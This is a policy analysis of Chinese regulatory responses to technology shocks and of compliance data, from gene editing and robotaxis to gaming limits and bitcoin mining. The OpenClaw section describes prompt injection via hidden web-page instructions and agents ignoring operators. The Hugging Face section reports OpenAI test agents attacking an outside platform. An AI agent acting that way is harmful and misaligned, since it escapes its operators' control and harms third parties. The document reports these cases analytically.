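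The same day, the health ministry ordered the Guangdong provincial authorities to investigate. On 29 November, day 3, the health and science ministries and the national science association ordered a halt. Xu Nanping, a vice-minister of science, called the experiment "shocking and unacceptable", according to the National Health Commission's *Researcher who edited human gene suspended* (2018). In the Xinhua wording quoted in BusinessLIVE's *China orders halt to gene editing after outcry over babies* (2018), the halt applied only to the research of "relevant personnel", meaning the people involved. Other laboratories could keep working, although headlines made the halt sound like a ban on gene editing.

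Provincial investigators reported on 21 January 2019, day 56, that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval, and his university dismissed him. On 30 December 2019, day 399, a Shenzhen court convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, since none of them was a qualified doctor. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Editing embryos for reproduction was not a crime in China. Health ministry rules from 2003 prohibited it but carried no criminal penalties, so a licensed doctor who did the same thing would have been harder to prosecute.

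The legislature closed that gap in stages. The Civil Code, passed in May 2020, requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to respect the law, human health and ethics. An amendment to the Criminal Law, passed on 26 December 2020, day 761, made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The amendment took effect on 1 March 2021.

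Rules for everyday research took far longer, even though officials started on them quickly. The health commission published a draft regulation on new biomedical technologies on 26 February 2019, day 92. The final text, the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), is dated 28 September 2025, day 2,498, and took effect on 1 May 2026. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write that regulators meanwhile kept refining the rules on drugs while the rules on medical techniques lagged behind. Gene and cell therapies can fall under either set of rules, so officials may have needed time to settle the boundary between them. The criminal law had also already dealt with the case that embarrassed the country, so officials had less reason to hurry.

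### Facial recognition

In October 2019 a wildlife park in Hangzhou told annual pass holders they would have to register their faces to get in. Guo Bing, a law professor who held a pass, refused and sued on 28 October. Chinese media called it the country's first lawsuit over facial recognition, and it became the focus of a wider argument about face scans in schools, shops and housing compounds. A district court ordered the park to delete his facial data in November 2020. In March 2021 state television's annual consumer rights programme showed that shops were using cameras to identify customers without their knowledge.

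Apart from some local rules, the first general restriction came on 28 July 2021, day 639, when the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation of existing law for civil cases. It made businesses liable for scanning people's faces unlawfully and barred property managers from making face scans the only way into a building. It exempted uses that protect public security or respond to a health emergency. The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect on 1 November 2021, likewise allowed identification cameras in public places when they were necessary for public security.

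The CAC published draft rules specifically on facial recognition on 8 August 2023, day 1,380. Its leadership approved the final text on 30 September 2024, and the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the measures on 13 March 2025, day 1,963, with effect from 1 June 2025. Businesses may not make face scans the only way to verify identity where another method would work, and nobody may install facial recognition equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. Organisations must file with the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people, ten times the threshold in the draft. The measures exempt research and the training of algorithms.

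The draft facial recognition rule took 583 days to become binding, compared with 90 days for the generative AI measures. Until then, facial recognition companies operated under general privacy law and the court's interpretation.

### Why the first steps came at such different speeds

| Case | Day 0 | First act | Binding rule | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Fukushima accident, 11 March 2011 | Day 5: approvals suspended | Day 5, as a State Council decision; Nuclear Safety Law on day 2,366 | Day 593, with tighter conditions |
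| High-speed rail | Wenzhou crash, 23 July 2011 | Day 18: approvals halted and speeds cut | Day 18, as a State Council decision | Approvals: no clear date, but expansion planned by day 437; top speed: day 2,252 |
| Gene editing | He's announcement, 26 November 2018 | Day 3: research by those involved halted | Day 761: new crime; day 2,498: dedicated regulation | No announced end |
| Facial recognition | Guo's lawsuit, 28 October 2019 | Day 639: court interpretation | Day 1,963 | Still in force |

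The facial recognition dates treat Guo's lawsuit as the shock, although officials may not have seen it as requiring action. Counting from the March 2021 television programme instead would shorten the wait for a first official action to about four and a half months, which is still far longer than in the other three cases.

Chinese authorities acted quickly on gene editing at first, but took even longer to issue a dedicated regulation than they did for facial recognition. Unlike with gene editing, no national authority intervened early on facial recognition, and there are several possible reasons for this.

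Death tolls don't explain the difference well. Neither Fukushima nor He Jiankui's experiment killed anyone in China. In April 2008 two trains collided on a conventional line in Shandong, killing 72 people, more than at Wenzhou. The government dismissed railway officials but ordered no comparable halt, and that November it sped up railway building to stimulate the economy. The Wenzhou crash drew a stronger response because high-speed rail was a national showcase, and because by 2011 millions of people could discuss the crash online before censors caught up. He's experiment had embarrassed the country in front of foreign scientists. After Fukushima, officials had to reassure a frightened public about China's own reactors. In all three cases an event on a known date made it politically risky for leaders to seem idle, whereas complaints about facial recognition built up gradually, so leaders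 never had to make a decision on a particular day.

Licensing explains the form of the response better than its speed. Nuclear and railway projects needed central approval, so the State Council could stop new ones at a single meeting. The 2026 freeze on robotaxi permits worked the same way. Gene editing had no equivalent permit, but officials acted within three days by suspending the people responsible. A shop or a property manager could buy a facial recognition camera without asking any national regulator, so regulators had no approval to withhold and no short list of people to suspend. They could still have summoned the large camera makers or run a campaign against housing compounds. They did neither on a national scale before 2021, which suggests that they did not see much urgency.

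The most popular explanation for the delay is the state's own use of facial recognition. Police rely on the technology, and many buildings scanned faces at the door during the pandemic, so officials had reason to avoid strict limits. The CAC also needed the agreement of the Ministry of Public Security. The final measures came out 164 days after the CAC's leadership approved them, compared with 48 days for the generative AI rules, even though more agencies had to sign those. However, no public record explains the wait, and the police had little reason to oppose rules that left room for public security.

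A state interest in a technology doesn't always prevent quick action either. The government ran the railways and owned the main nuclear companies, and it restricted both within weeks. But the restrictions protected what it had already built. Reactors kept running, construction continued at approved sites, and trains ran more slowly instead of stopping. The state's interest may therefore do more to limit the extent of restrictions than to delay them.

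An accident caused by an AI system would happen on a specific date and probably have victims, so officials would most likely take their first action as quickly as they did after Fukushima or He's announcement. They could freeze filings or permits if the system were a public chatbot or a robotaxi. If a company used the model only internally, there would be no permit to freeze, as with He's experiment, and officials would probably start by suspending the people and the laboratory involved.

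## Responses to AI failures and security scares, 2024–2026

Since 2024 Chinese authorities have dealt with AI failures and security scares on city streets, expressways and office computers. These events did far less damage than the Wenzhou crash, but they are the most direct evidence of how officials react when an AI system is at fault. The robotaxi outage in Wuhan is the best documented, though much of the official response to it is known only from unnamed sources.

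### The night the robotaxis stopped

At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, taxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless service, began stopping on Wuhan's main roads and elevated expressways, according to the police report in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Reuters reported that the police said nobody was hurt. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), published 100 days later, adds that several vehicles rear-ended stopped taxis and that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police got them out.

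The police blamed a "system failure" and gave no details. According to 数智研究社, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a procedure that stopped each car where it was. Stopping in place is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it works badly when a hundred cars do it at once on a ring road. Robotaxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, had stalled in San Francisco the previous December after a power cut knocked out traffic lights.

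On 1 April Baidu's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended all rides in Wuhan. The next day the city's transport bureau said it was investigating the cause and would publish its findings, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

### What officials announced and what leaked

The national response began on 14 April, day 14, when departments of MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport held a joint meeting on road testing. They told local authorities to inspect their pilot schemes, correct any problems and improve their emergency response. Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) mentions "recent safety events" but not Baidu, Wuhan or permits. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) linked the response to the Wuhan outage.

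The permit freeze became public only through Bloomberg's 29 April report. The three ministries did not answer questions about it, and Reuters could not verify the report.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Step | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 1 | Apollo Go stops all service in Wuhan | Baidu's customer service; unnamed sources link it to the official investigation |
| 14 April | 14 | Three ministries order local self-inspections | Official announcement |
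| By 29 April | 29 at the latest | Authorities stop issuing new permits | Unnamed sources |
| Late June | About 90 | Industry-wide safety review ends | Unnamed sources |
| By 23 July | 114 at the latest | Permits resume in some cities | Unnamed sources |
| 3 August | 125 | Apollo Go takes bookings again in three Wuhan districts | Press and users' reports |
| 25 August | 147 | Legislature reviews a draft traffic law with a chapter on self-driving cars | Official announcement |

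This makes the first act hard to date. If Wuhan officials ordered Baidu's cars off the road, they acted within a day. If Baidu stopped the service itself, the first act was the freeze, which began sometime in April. The announced order of 14 April doesn't settle the date, because it told local governments to carry out checks but did not itself put any new limit on companies.

On 1 April the OECD's *CaoCao Inc. Begins Unmanned Robotaxi Road Testing in Hangzhou* (2026) reported that the ride-hailing company CaoCao had won approval to test cars with nobody inside, so officials were still granting permits shortly before the outage. On 6 May, during the freeze, three Chongqing city departments issued rules for testing highly automated cars on motorways. Cities could evidently keep preparing for more tests while national officials withheld permits.

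At least one rule was already being drafted. On 13 April, the day before the ministries met, MIIT closed a consultation on five draft mandatory standards, including one on the safety of self-driving systems, according to Digital Policy Alert. Drafters finished the final-approval version of the self-driving standard on 16 June, day 77. It requires a car to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance using its onboard systems, 数智研究社 reports. This requirement seems to address what went wrong in Wuhan, but it is unclear whether the drafters added it because of the outage or had already included it.

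### Reopening without an explanation

The freeze lasted between two and four months, depending on when in April it began and when in July it ended, much shorter than the 593-day freeze on nuclear approvals after Fukushima. Nobody had died in Wuhan. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, another Bloomberg report, took the reopening as a sign that Beijing was again prioritizing technologies in which it competes with the United States. One of the first new permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, where the city government had just lowered the barriers to entry.

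Baidu waited longer to resume service in Wuhan, its largest market. On 9 July most of its cars there were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks, although residents had begun to film a few on the roads, some with safety drivers. On 3 August customers could book rides again in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily found that rides worked normally in one district, but customers in another waited a long time without any car accepting their order. The service avoided the busy city centre.

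The freeze did not slow Baidu abroad. The company began road tests in Switzerland in June and in London at the end of July.

The Wuhan transport bureau promised on 2 April to explain the outage, but as of early September, five months after it happened, the public still had no official explanation, and Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor what it had fixed. After the Wenzhou crash, the government published an inquiry report within about five months. In April, officials told every pilot city to check for faults without saying publicly what the fault had been. They may have told the other operators privately, since a safety review would make little sense otherwise. But passengers and outside engineers can't judge whether a similar failure could happen again, and it is hard to say what Baidu had to prove before its cars could return.

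The draft Road Traffic Safety Law would go further than the permit freeze by making the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the self-driving function is on, unless the company can prove that the function was not to blame (*道路交通安全法拟修订*, Beijing News, 2026). Cars would also have to pass a test of whether they follow traffic rules before they could be registered.

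The Wuhan incident can't have been the main reason for the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which has 170 articles and also covers electric bicycles, drunk driving and abandoned cars. Legal Daily's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026) lists balancing development and safety, including the growth of the self-driving industry, as the draft's first guiding principle. If the draft goes through the usual three readings, the legislature could pass it in late December at the earliest.

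### The first freeze, after the protests of 2024

Officials had frozen robotaxi permits once before. In 2024, Wuhan residents protested against Apollo Go because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs. The Star reported that regulators stopped approvals late that year to calm the public and resumed them in early 2025. It gave no exact dates, but the freeze apparently lasted several months, about as long as the one in 2026.

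The protests drew national attention in the summer of 2024, so regulators seem to have waited months to act, compared with four weeks or less after the outage. The anger about jobs had built up gradually, like the complaints about facial recognition.

The first freeze also shows that Beijing will restrict an AI system that hasn't malfunctioned. There was no fault to repair in 2024, so regulators were probably waiting for public anger to subside before they lifted the freeze. The April 2026 report says Beijing was again weighing safety and public anger over job losses from AI against its wish to lead the industry, so the second freeze may not have been only about safety.

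### The Xiaomi crash and a notice written before it

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Xiaomi said the car had been travelling at 116 kilometres an hour with its driver-assistance system on, and that the driver took over seconds before the impact, after the system warned of an obstacle. The system could steer and brake but needed an attentive driver. The crash set off a national debate about carmakers that advertised such systems as if they were self-driving.

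Within three weeks MIIT met nearly 60 representatives of the major carmakers. It told them to test driver-assistance systems fully, make clear what the systems can't do and stop exaggerated or false advertising, as the trade news service SMM reported on 17 April in *MIIT* (2025).

The main rule came before the crash, so this doesn't count as a new advertising rule made within weeks of it. The meeting told companies to follow a notice that MIIT and the market regulator had issued on 25 February, 32 days before the crash. According to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, that notice tightened the approval and recall of cars with driver assistance and the control of software updates sent to cars already sold. The crash almost certainly explains why the ministry gathered the whole industry when it did.

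A stronger ban is still in draft. The 2026 draft traffic law would forbid manufacturers and importers from running false or exaggerated advertising for self-driving functions. The legislature first considered the draft 514 days after the crash.

As far as is known, the ministry did not order carmakers to switch off driver assistance in cars already sold, although the companies could have done so with a software update. That would have been a drastic step, since many customers had paid for the feature. But the case suggests that three deaths are not necessarily enough for officials to shut down an AI function across an industry, at least when a human driver shares the blame.

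### OpenClaw: warnings and subsidies in the same week

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that an Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, released in November 2025. A user sends it an instruction through a messaging app such as WeChat. A language model breaks the task into steps, and OpenClaw carries them out on the computer by opening files, controlling the browser or running other programs. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) explains that a non-technical person can install OpenClaw in less than an hour with some guidance.

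By early March 2026 OpenClaw had nearly 290,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers* (2026). Chinese users called it "the lobster", after its logo. Tencent, Alibaba and several AI start-ups released their own versions, and the big cloud companies offered one-click installation.

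No disaster preceded the official response. One user reported that the agent had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage, but officials were mainly worried about what the software could do on a sensitive network. An agent needs wide access to be useful, and anyone who takes control of it gets the same access. Attackers can also obtain passwords or keys without breaking in, by hiding instructions for the agent on a web page.

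The restrictions were not published. Bloomberg reported on 11 March, citing people familiar with the matter, that government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in the previous few days (The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). Some notices barred employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on their own phones if these were connected to the company's network. Others only required approval first. Some staff who had already installed it had to tell their superiors, who might order its removal. One source said the ban also covered the families of military personnel.

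The technical agencies, by contrast, published their warnings:

- On 10 March CNCERT, China's national technical team for computer network emergencies, called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", as Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, reports.
- At about the same time, a vulnerability-sharing platform run by MIIT issued six dos and six don'ts. Its advice, in the full text on the news site Huanqiu, was to give the agent as few permissions as possible, keep it off the open internet and have a person confirm important actions.
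- A separate warning for industrial companies, which Huanqiu also published, said they should in principle not give OpenClaw system-level permissions. It warned that the agent could ignore an operator's lawful commands, stop a production line or cause an accident.
- On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association issued guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

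None of these documents banned the public from using the software. The MIIT platform's advice did consider a small loss of control, warning that a trading agent without an emergency stop could keep placing orders. It recommended automatic cut-offs and human review.

While these warnings were coming out, local governments were offering companies money to use OpenClaw. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft support measures on 7 March, and a high-tech zone in Wuxi followed on 9 March, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026). Longgang offered up to 2 million yuan for projects and up to 10 million yuan in seed funding. It also planned "lobster service zones" that would install OpenClaw free of charge, as Shenzhen Government Online reported.

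At least seven local governments offered money within days, with up to 20 million yuan available to a single recipient, according to The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies*. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, notes that the subsidies came from districts, while the cities of Beijing and Shanghai offered no money specifically for OpenClaw. Shanghai did promote the software through a developer competition.

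These policies were less contradictory than they look. The premier's annual work report had just mentioned AI agents for the first time, which gave district officials a clear signal to promote them. The agencies responsible for security wanted agents kept away from state secrets and bank systems. Both groups could get what they wanted as long as the limits applied mainly to state bodies. The arrangement might not survive a serious accident at a subsidised private company, because central officials would then probably have to choose between promotion and security.

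OpenClaw was also hard to restrict for other reasons. Regulators had no permit they could freeze, and anyone could copy the code. Its creator lived abroad and had joined OpenAI in February, so summoning him was not a practical option for Chinese regulators. They could have summoned the cloud companies that offered one-click installation, but there is no report that they did.

Over the next few months, the authorities mostly supported the technology. In June they issued the first national standard for connecting AI agents, including a form of digital identity card for each agent. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the standard aimed to cut costs and improve security so that more companies would adopt agents.

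### What kept running

In all four episodes officials restricted something narrower than the technology itself:

| Episode | What officials restricted | What kept running | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, late 2024 | New permits | Fleets already on the road | No known notice |
| Driver assistance, April 2025 | Advertising and untested features | Systems in cars already sold | Yes |
| OpenClaw, March 2026 | Use at state bodies and banks | Use by private companies and the public | Advice yes, bans no |
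| Robotaxis, April 2026 | New permits, and probably Baidu's service in Wuhan | Rivals' fleets in other cities | Self-inspections yes, freeze no |

Freezing a service's growth does less damage than shutting the service down. In April 2026 Baidu's rival Pony AI said its robotaxis were running normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and WeRide, another competitor, said the same of its services in China, so their passengers had no reason to notice the freeze. Baidu's shares fell by at most 3.9 percent on the day of the report and those of the two rivals by about 2 percent, far less than Alibaba lost in 2020 or Tencent in 2023.

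Baidu, the company at the centre of the failure, fared much worse. Its customers in Wuhan lost the service for four months, whereas Didi's existing customers could still order rides while the CAC investigated the company. The difference makes sense because Didi's offence concerned data and a share listing, which did not make its cars less safe. A company whose AI system had hurt people would probably be treated as Baidu was in Wuhan, or worse, while its competitors kept operating under closer inspection.

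This pattern would offer much less protection if many companies' systems shared the same flaw. A robotaxi operator's cloud failure stops only its own cars, but dozens of companies may build products on one open-source model. If that model caused an accident, letting the other companies carry on would leave the cause in place. OpenClaw came closest to this situation, and outside the state sector officials relied mostly on advice.

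Officials published the inspections and technical warnings but not the strictest steps, the permit freeze and the OpenClaw bans. An unpublished restriction is easier to loosen without admitting a mistake, and it can apply differently to different organisations, as the OpenClaw notices did. But people who rely on official documents will see the Chinese response as slower and milder than it is. Someone who read only the published documents on the Wuhan case would think Beijing did little more than ask cities to check their own work.

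### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI incident abroad tested whether Beijing would react as quickly as it had to Fukushima. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents running on its most advanced models, including an unreleased one. From 11 to 13 July the agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took days to realise that the attackers were its own agents and disclosed this on 21 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI模型失控始末* (2026), which relayed a Reuters investigation.

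Chinese state media covered the story quickly. On 23 July the Global Times published *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), which focused on Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, after leading American models refused to help analyse the attack. The experts it quoted argued for open technology and international cooperation. The headline overstates the model's role, because Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion before using GLM-5.2 to investigate it, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks*.

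Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, took the danger more seriously. On 28 July it published a video in which experts discussed whether AI could "rebel", and on 29 August it examined how defenders could spot risky behaviour by groups of AI agents and limit the harm.

There is no sign that a Chinese ministry responded with a statement or a restriction. The government's public message on AI that week concerned trade. China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (27 July 2026) reported its protest to Washington. Regulators could have privately asked Chinese developers to check their own test systems, as they asked cities to check their robotaxi pilots in April, but such a request might not have leaked.

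The comparison with Fukushima suggests why Beijing stayed quiet. In 2011 people in China worried about their own reactors, whereas the Hugging Face attack harmed nobody in China and embarrassed an American company. That made it more useful as an argument for Chinese models than as a reason to restrict them. This is only one case, and a foreign incident that killed people or spread to Chinese networks could easily have a different effect. Foreign harm can also influence Chinese rules more slowly, as American lawsuits over companion chatbots did.

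OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test. The CAC's generative AI rules would not cover such a test at a Chinese laboratory, and no official is known to have proposed extending them to internal tests since the break-in.

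## What playtime, mining and market data show about compliance

The dates on notices show how quickly Chinese authorities restrict a technology, but not whether companies and people obey. Official accounts tend to report success. In November 2022, little more than a year after the strictest gaming limit, an official report claimed victory over minors' gaming addiction. The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) considered that claim premature. Researchers have independently measured the effects on minors' gaming, bitcoin mining and platform companies. Large companies seem to have complied almost at once, while a good deal of the gaming and mining continued covertly.

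### Seven billion hours of play

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the November 2019 limit, which allowed minors 90 minutes of play on an ordinary day. It used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track playtime. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play in more than a million games, over the 11 weeks before the limit and the 11 weeks after it. They contained about 2.4 billion player profiles, more than China's population, so many people must have had several.

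The researchers counted a profile as playing heavily in a given week if it logged more than four hours of play a day on six days. They took this threshold from an earlier study, though experts don't agree on how to define heavy play. A minor who obeyed the limit could not have reached that threshold.

Heavy play did not fall after the limit. On average, 0.77 percent of profiles played heavily before it and 0.88 percent after it, or 1.14 times as many. The team had decided in advance that only a ratio of 2 would matter in practice, so it treated the rise as no meaningful change. Over the same weeks, heavy play rose by more in Belgium, Poland, Russia and Sweden. Heavy play also did not fall among 10,000 profiles that had played every week. The team kept following any of these that seemed to leave China after the limit, because players using a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location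 would appear to have left. A similar comparison for the stricter limit of September 2021 found that heavy play rose from 0.44 to 0.59 percent of profiles.

The biggest weakness is that Unity's records don't include players' ages. Tencent said minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playtime on its games in September 2020. If their share was similar in Unity's data, halving their playtime would have cut total hours by only about 3 percent. Average weekly play per profile rose by 7 percent over the same period, enough to hide a change of that size. Heavy play could have fallen by half only if minors had made up at least half of all heavy players. The researchers acknowledge the missing ages but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. The data don't seem detailed enough to support that conclusion. They do show that heavy gaming overall did not visibly fall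 after the limit in the part of the market they cover.

That part consists mostly of games from small developers. But Tencent, which uses facial recognition to catch children on their parents' accounts, reported that by late 2022 minors accounted for only 0.7 percent of playtime on its games, about a ninth of their share two years earlier, according to The China Project. Zendle and colleagues suggest that some of them may have moved to small companies' games that didn't check ages. Tencent's figure is also probably too low, because a child who gets past the checks on a grandparent's account counts as an adult.

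### What children and parents told surveys

Studies of the 2021 limit that have data on players' ages generally find that minors played less. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Zhejian Wang, 2026) uses a national household survey to compare 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the limit covered, with 18- and 19-year-olds, whom it did not. The difference between the two groups' changes from 2020 to 2022 is the effect of the limit, provided the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

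An earlier version of Wang's paper estimates that, among high-school students, minors' internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day, or 21 percent, compared with older students' use. The share of minors who played games at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58 percent. Across all 16- to 19-year-olds, including those not in high school, the effect on whether they played was small and could have been due to chance.

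The 56-minute drop is suspiciously large. By Wang's calculation, a typical high-school student played about 74 minutes a day before the limit and could legally average about 26 minutes after it, so full compliance would have cut playtime by only about 48 minutes. Something else may also have reduced minors' time online, or some of them may have underreported it to interviewers to appear compliant. The published version describes compliance as "substantial but incomplete" and finds no detectable short-run improvement in school results.

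Surveys that asked children whether they had broken the rule produced widely different answers. Three months after the limit began, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers*, surveyed 430 children and teenagers who had played at least two hours a day. About 14 percent said they used a relative's identity and 3 percent said they rented an account, so the researchers counted nearly 85 percent as compliant. But they had recruited pupils through their teachers, which probably made some reluctant to admit breaking a national rule.

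A follow-up, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,715 young people and put compliance at 93.6 percent. The same respondents said their playing had fallen from 60 to 44 minutes a day, but that is still about five hours a week, and the law allows three in an ordinary week. The paper notes that offline games, which the limit doesn't cover, may explain part of the gap, but the average is hard to reconcile with almost everyone obeying.

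Other surveys found much more evasion. Zhao (2024), in *Parents help children dodge time limits on online games*, collected three of them:

- In a newspaper think tank's survey of 1,156 parents, 58.5 percent said they had given their children their identity details for games.
- An industry report from 2023 found that 46.5 percent of respondents used someone else's identity or shared, bought or rented an account. Only 32.9 percent registered with their own identity.
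- Tong Bicheng, a 17-year-old intern at a legal aid centre, surveyed 1,108 minors in eight counties. More than 77 percent had registered with another person's identity.

One pupil in Tong's survey played for more than 12 hours a day at weekends. He got past facial recognition by telling his parents that a school survey needed to scan their faces. Children could also rent an adult's account for as little as 33 yuan (about $5) for two hours, according to The China Project's *After video game ban, Chinese kids turn to Douyin and livestreaming gamers*. Tencent sued more than 20 trading sites, but rentals remained easy to find.

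The rise from 14 percent to 77 percent doesn't necessarily mean that evasion grew fivefold. The surveys reached different children, and pupils may be more candid with a 17-year-old than with a researcher their teacher introduced.

The industry's own figures also suggest a modest effect. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that the share of minors playing no more than three hours a week rose from 67.76 percent in 2021 to 75.49 percent in 2022. So two-thirds of minors were already within the new weekly total, and the limit raised that share by only about 8 percentage points. By 2025 the share was 71 percent, according to the state magazine Banyuetan, which took this as proof that the limit works. But the figure also means that 29 percent of minors admitted to playing more than the law normally allows.

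Children who cut back on gaming often stayed on their phones. In the survey of 430 heavy players, 59 percent said they watched short videos when they couldn't play, and 36 percent said they played sports. In *Restricting Minors’ Online Gaming*, Wang found a similar shift in estimates of iPhone app downloads and revenue, in which games lost users while social media and e-books gained them.

### Bitcoin mining: from zero to a fifth in a month

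China hosted nearly half of the world's bitcoin mining in April 2021, shortly before provinces began closing mines. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's share was zero in July and August, 22.29 percent in September, and 21.11 percent in January 2022, when it was second only to the United States.

Because of how the Cambridge researchers locate miners, the figure of zero is doubtful proof that the crackdown worked, though PC Gamer's *China's illegal bitcoin miners go off-grid* called it "proof positive" at the time. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few pools report where their members' internet addresses are, and the researchers extrapolate from these to the whole world. These pools cover 32 to 38 percent of all mining.

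The mining data use internet addresses to locate miners, so a miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Germany is counted in Germany. Germany's share of world mining in the data is regularly about 3 percent and Ireland's about 2 percent, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either country.

Miners could not have rebuilt more than a fifth of the world's capacity in one month, because hidden sites on that scale take time to find or build. The researchers think many miners never stopped. In the first weeks after the ban, these miners probably hid behind foreign servers. But a distant connection slows a miner down and reduces its rewards, so miners switched to servers inside China as the risk seemed to fade, and the country reappeared in the data.

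The January figure is more believable than the zero, though it would be too low if some miners were still using foreign servers. It also shows that the ban had a large effect. China's share of the worldwide network fell from nearly half to about a fifth, and the network had almost recovered its pre-ban size by the end of 2021, so mining in China shrank by roughly half. The decline had stopped by then. Between September and January China's share slipped slightly, but computing power there rose from about 30 to about 40 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle miners race to solve). Small operators had spread out and found electricity off the grid. An industry insider told the South China Morning Post that miners used VPNs and varied their locations (*China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*).

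Trading is harder to measure, because it takes only a phone and an overseas exchange and uses no unusual amount of power. The best evidence that it continued may be the central bank's admission in 2025 that speculation was back, since officials had good reason to prefer announcing success. Chainalysis's estimate of stablecoin payments also suggests that trading continued, but it includes payments unrelated to speculation.

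### Share prices and the cost of an investigation

Event studies measure how investors reacted to the platform crackdown. Researchers predict a share's return from the wider market's movement, subtract that from its actual return, and call the difference an abnormal return.

*The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025) measures how Alibaba's shares reacted to the antitrust case against the company. When the regulator announced its investigation in December 2020, the abnormal return in Hong Kong was between −8.6 and −18.2 percent, depending on the calculation. When it announced the record fine in April 2021, the shares gained up to 7.3 percent in Hong Kong and 9.2 percent in New York. Investors had feared something worse, and the fine ended the uncertainty. The fine equaled between 1.8 and 4.2 percent of the market value Alibaba lost, compared with about 16 percent in similar European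 cases and 13 percent in American ones.

Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value*, found the same pattern among Chinese platforms between 2010 and 2022, with market value falling at the start of antitrust cases and rising at the end. European and American antitrust actions had only minor effects on American platforms. The researchers attribute the difference to how long and uncertain Chinese cases are and how much discretion investors think Chinese regulators have. This helps explain why large Chinese companies comply so quickly, since most of the cost comes before any penalty and cooperating is the most likely way to end the uncertainty.

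An event study can't separate two pieces of news that come out together, though. The Alibaba investigation and Ant's second summons became public on the same day, so the fall in Alibaba's shares reflects both. Raw market losses are even harder to interpret. Fortune (2020) reported that Tencent, Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan lost $260 billion in market value in two days after regulators published draft antitrust rules for platforms in November 2020. The exchange had halted Ant's listing only a week earlier, so some of that loss may reflect the halt.

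Share prices also reflect what investors expect, not what a company does. Khoo and colleagues looked for a change in the business itself by comparing Alibaba with a "synthetic Alibaba", built from similar firms to estimate how the company would have done without the case. They estimate that the case cut Alibaba's gross profit margin by 7 to 9 percent. A drop would be expected if Alibaba stopped forcing merchants to sell only on its sites, but margins can shrink for other reasons too.

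### Fewer start-ups near the big platforms

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, found that China's antitrust guidelines for platforms held back new firms, although restraining giant companies is supposed to make room for them. The paper compared 41 industries in which six big platforms had a strong presence with 127 others. In the year after the guidelines took effect in February 2021, monthly investments in the 41 industries fell by 22.66 percent and the number of new firms by 17.37 percent relative to the others, mainly because early-stage funding fell sharply.

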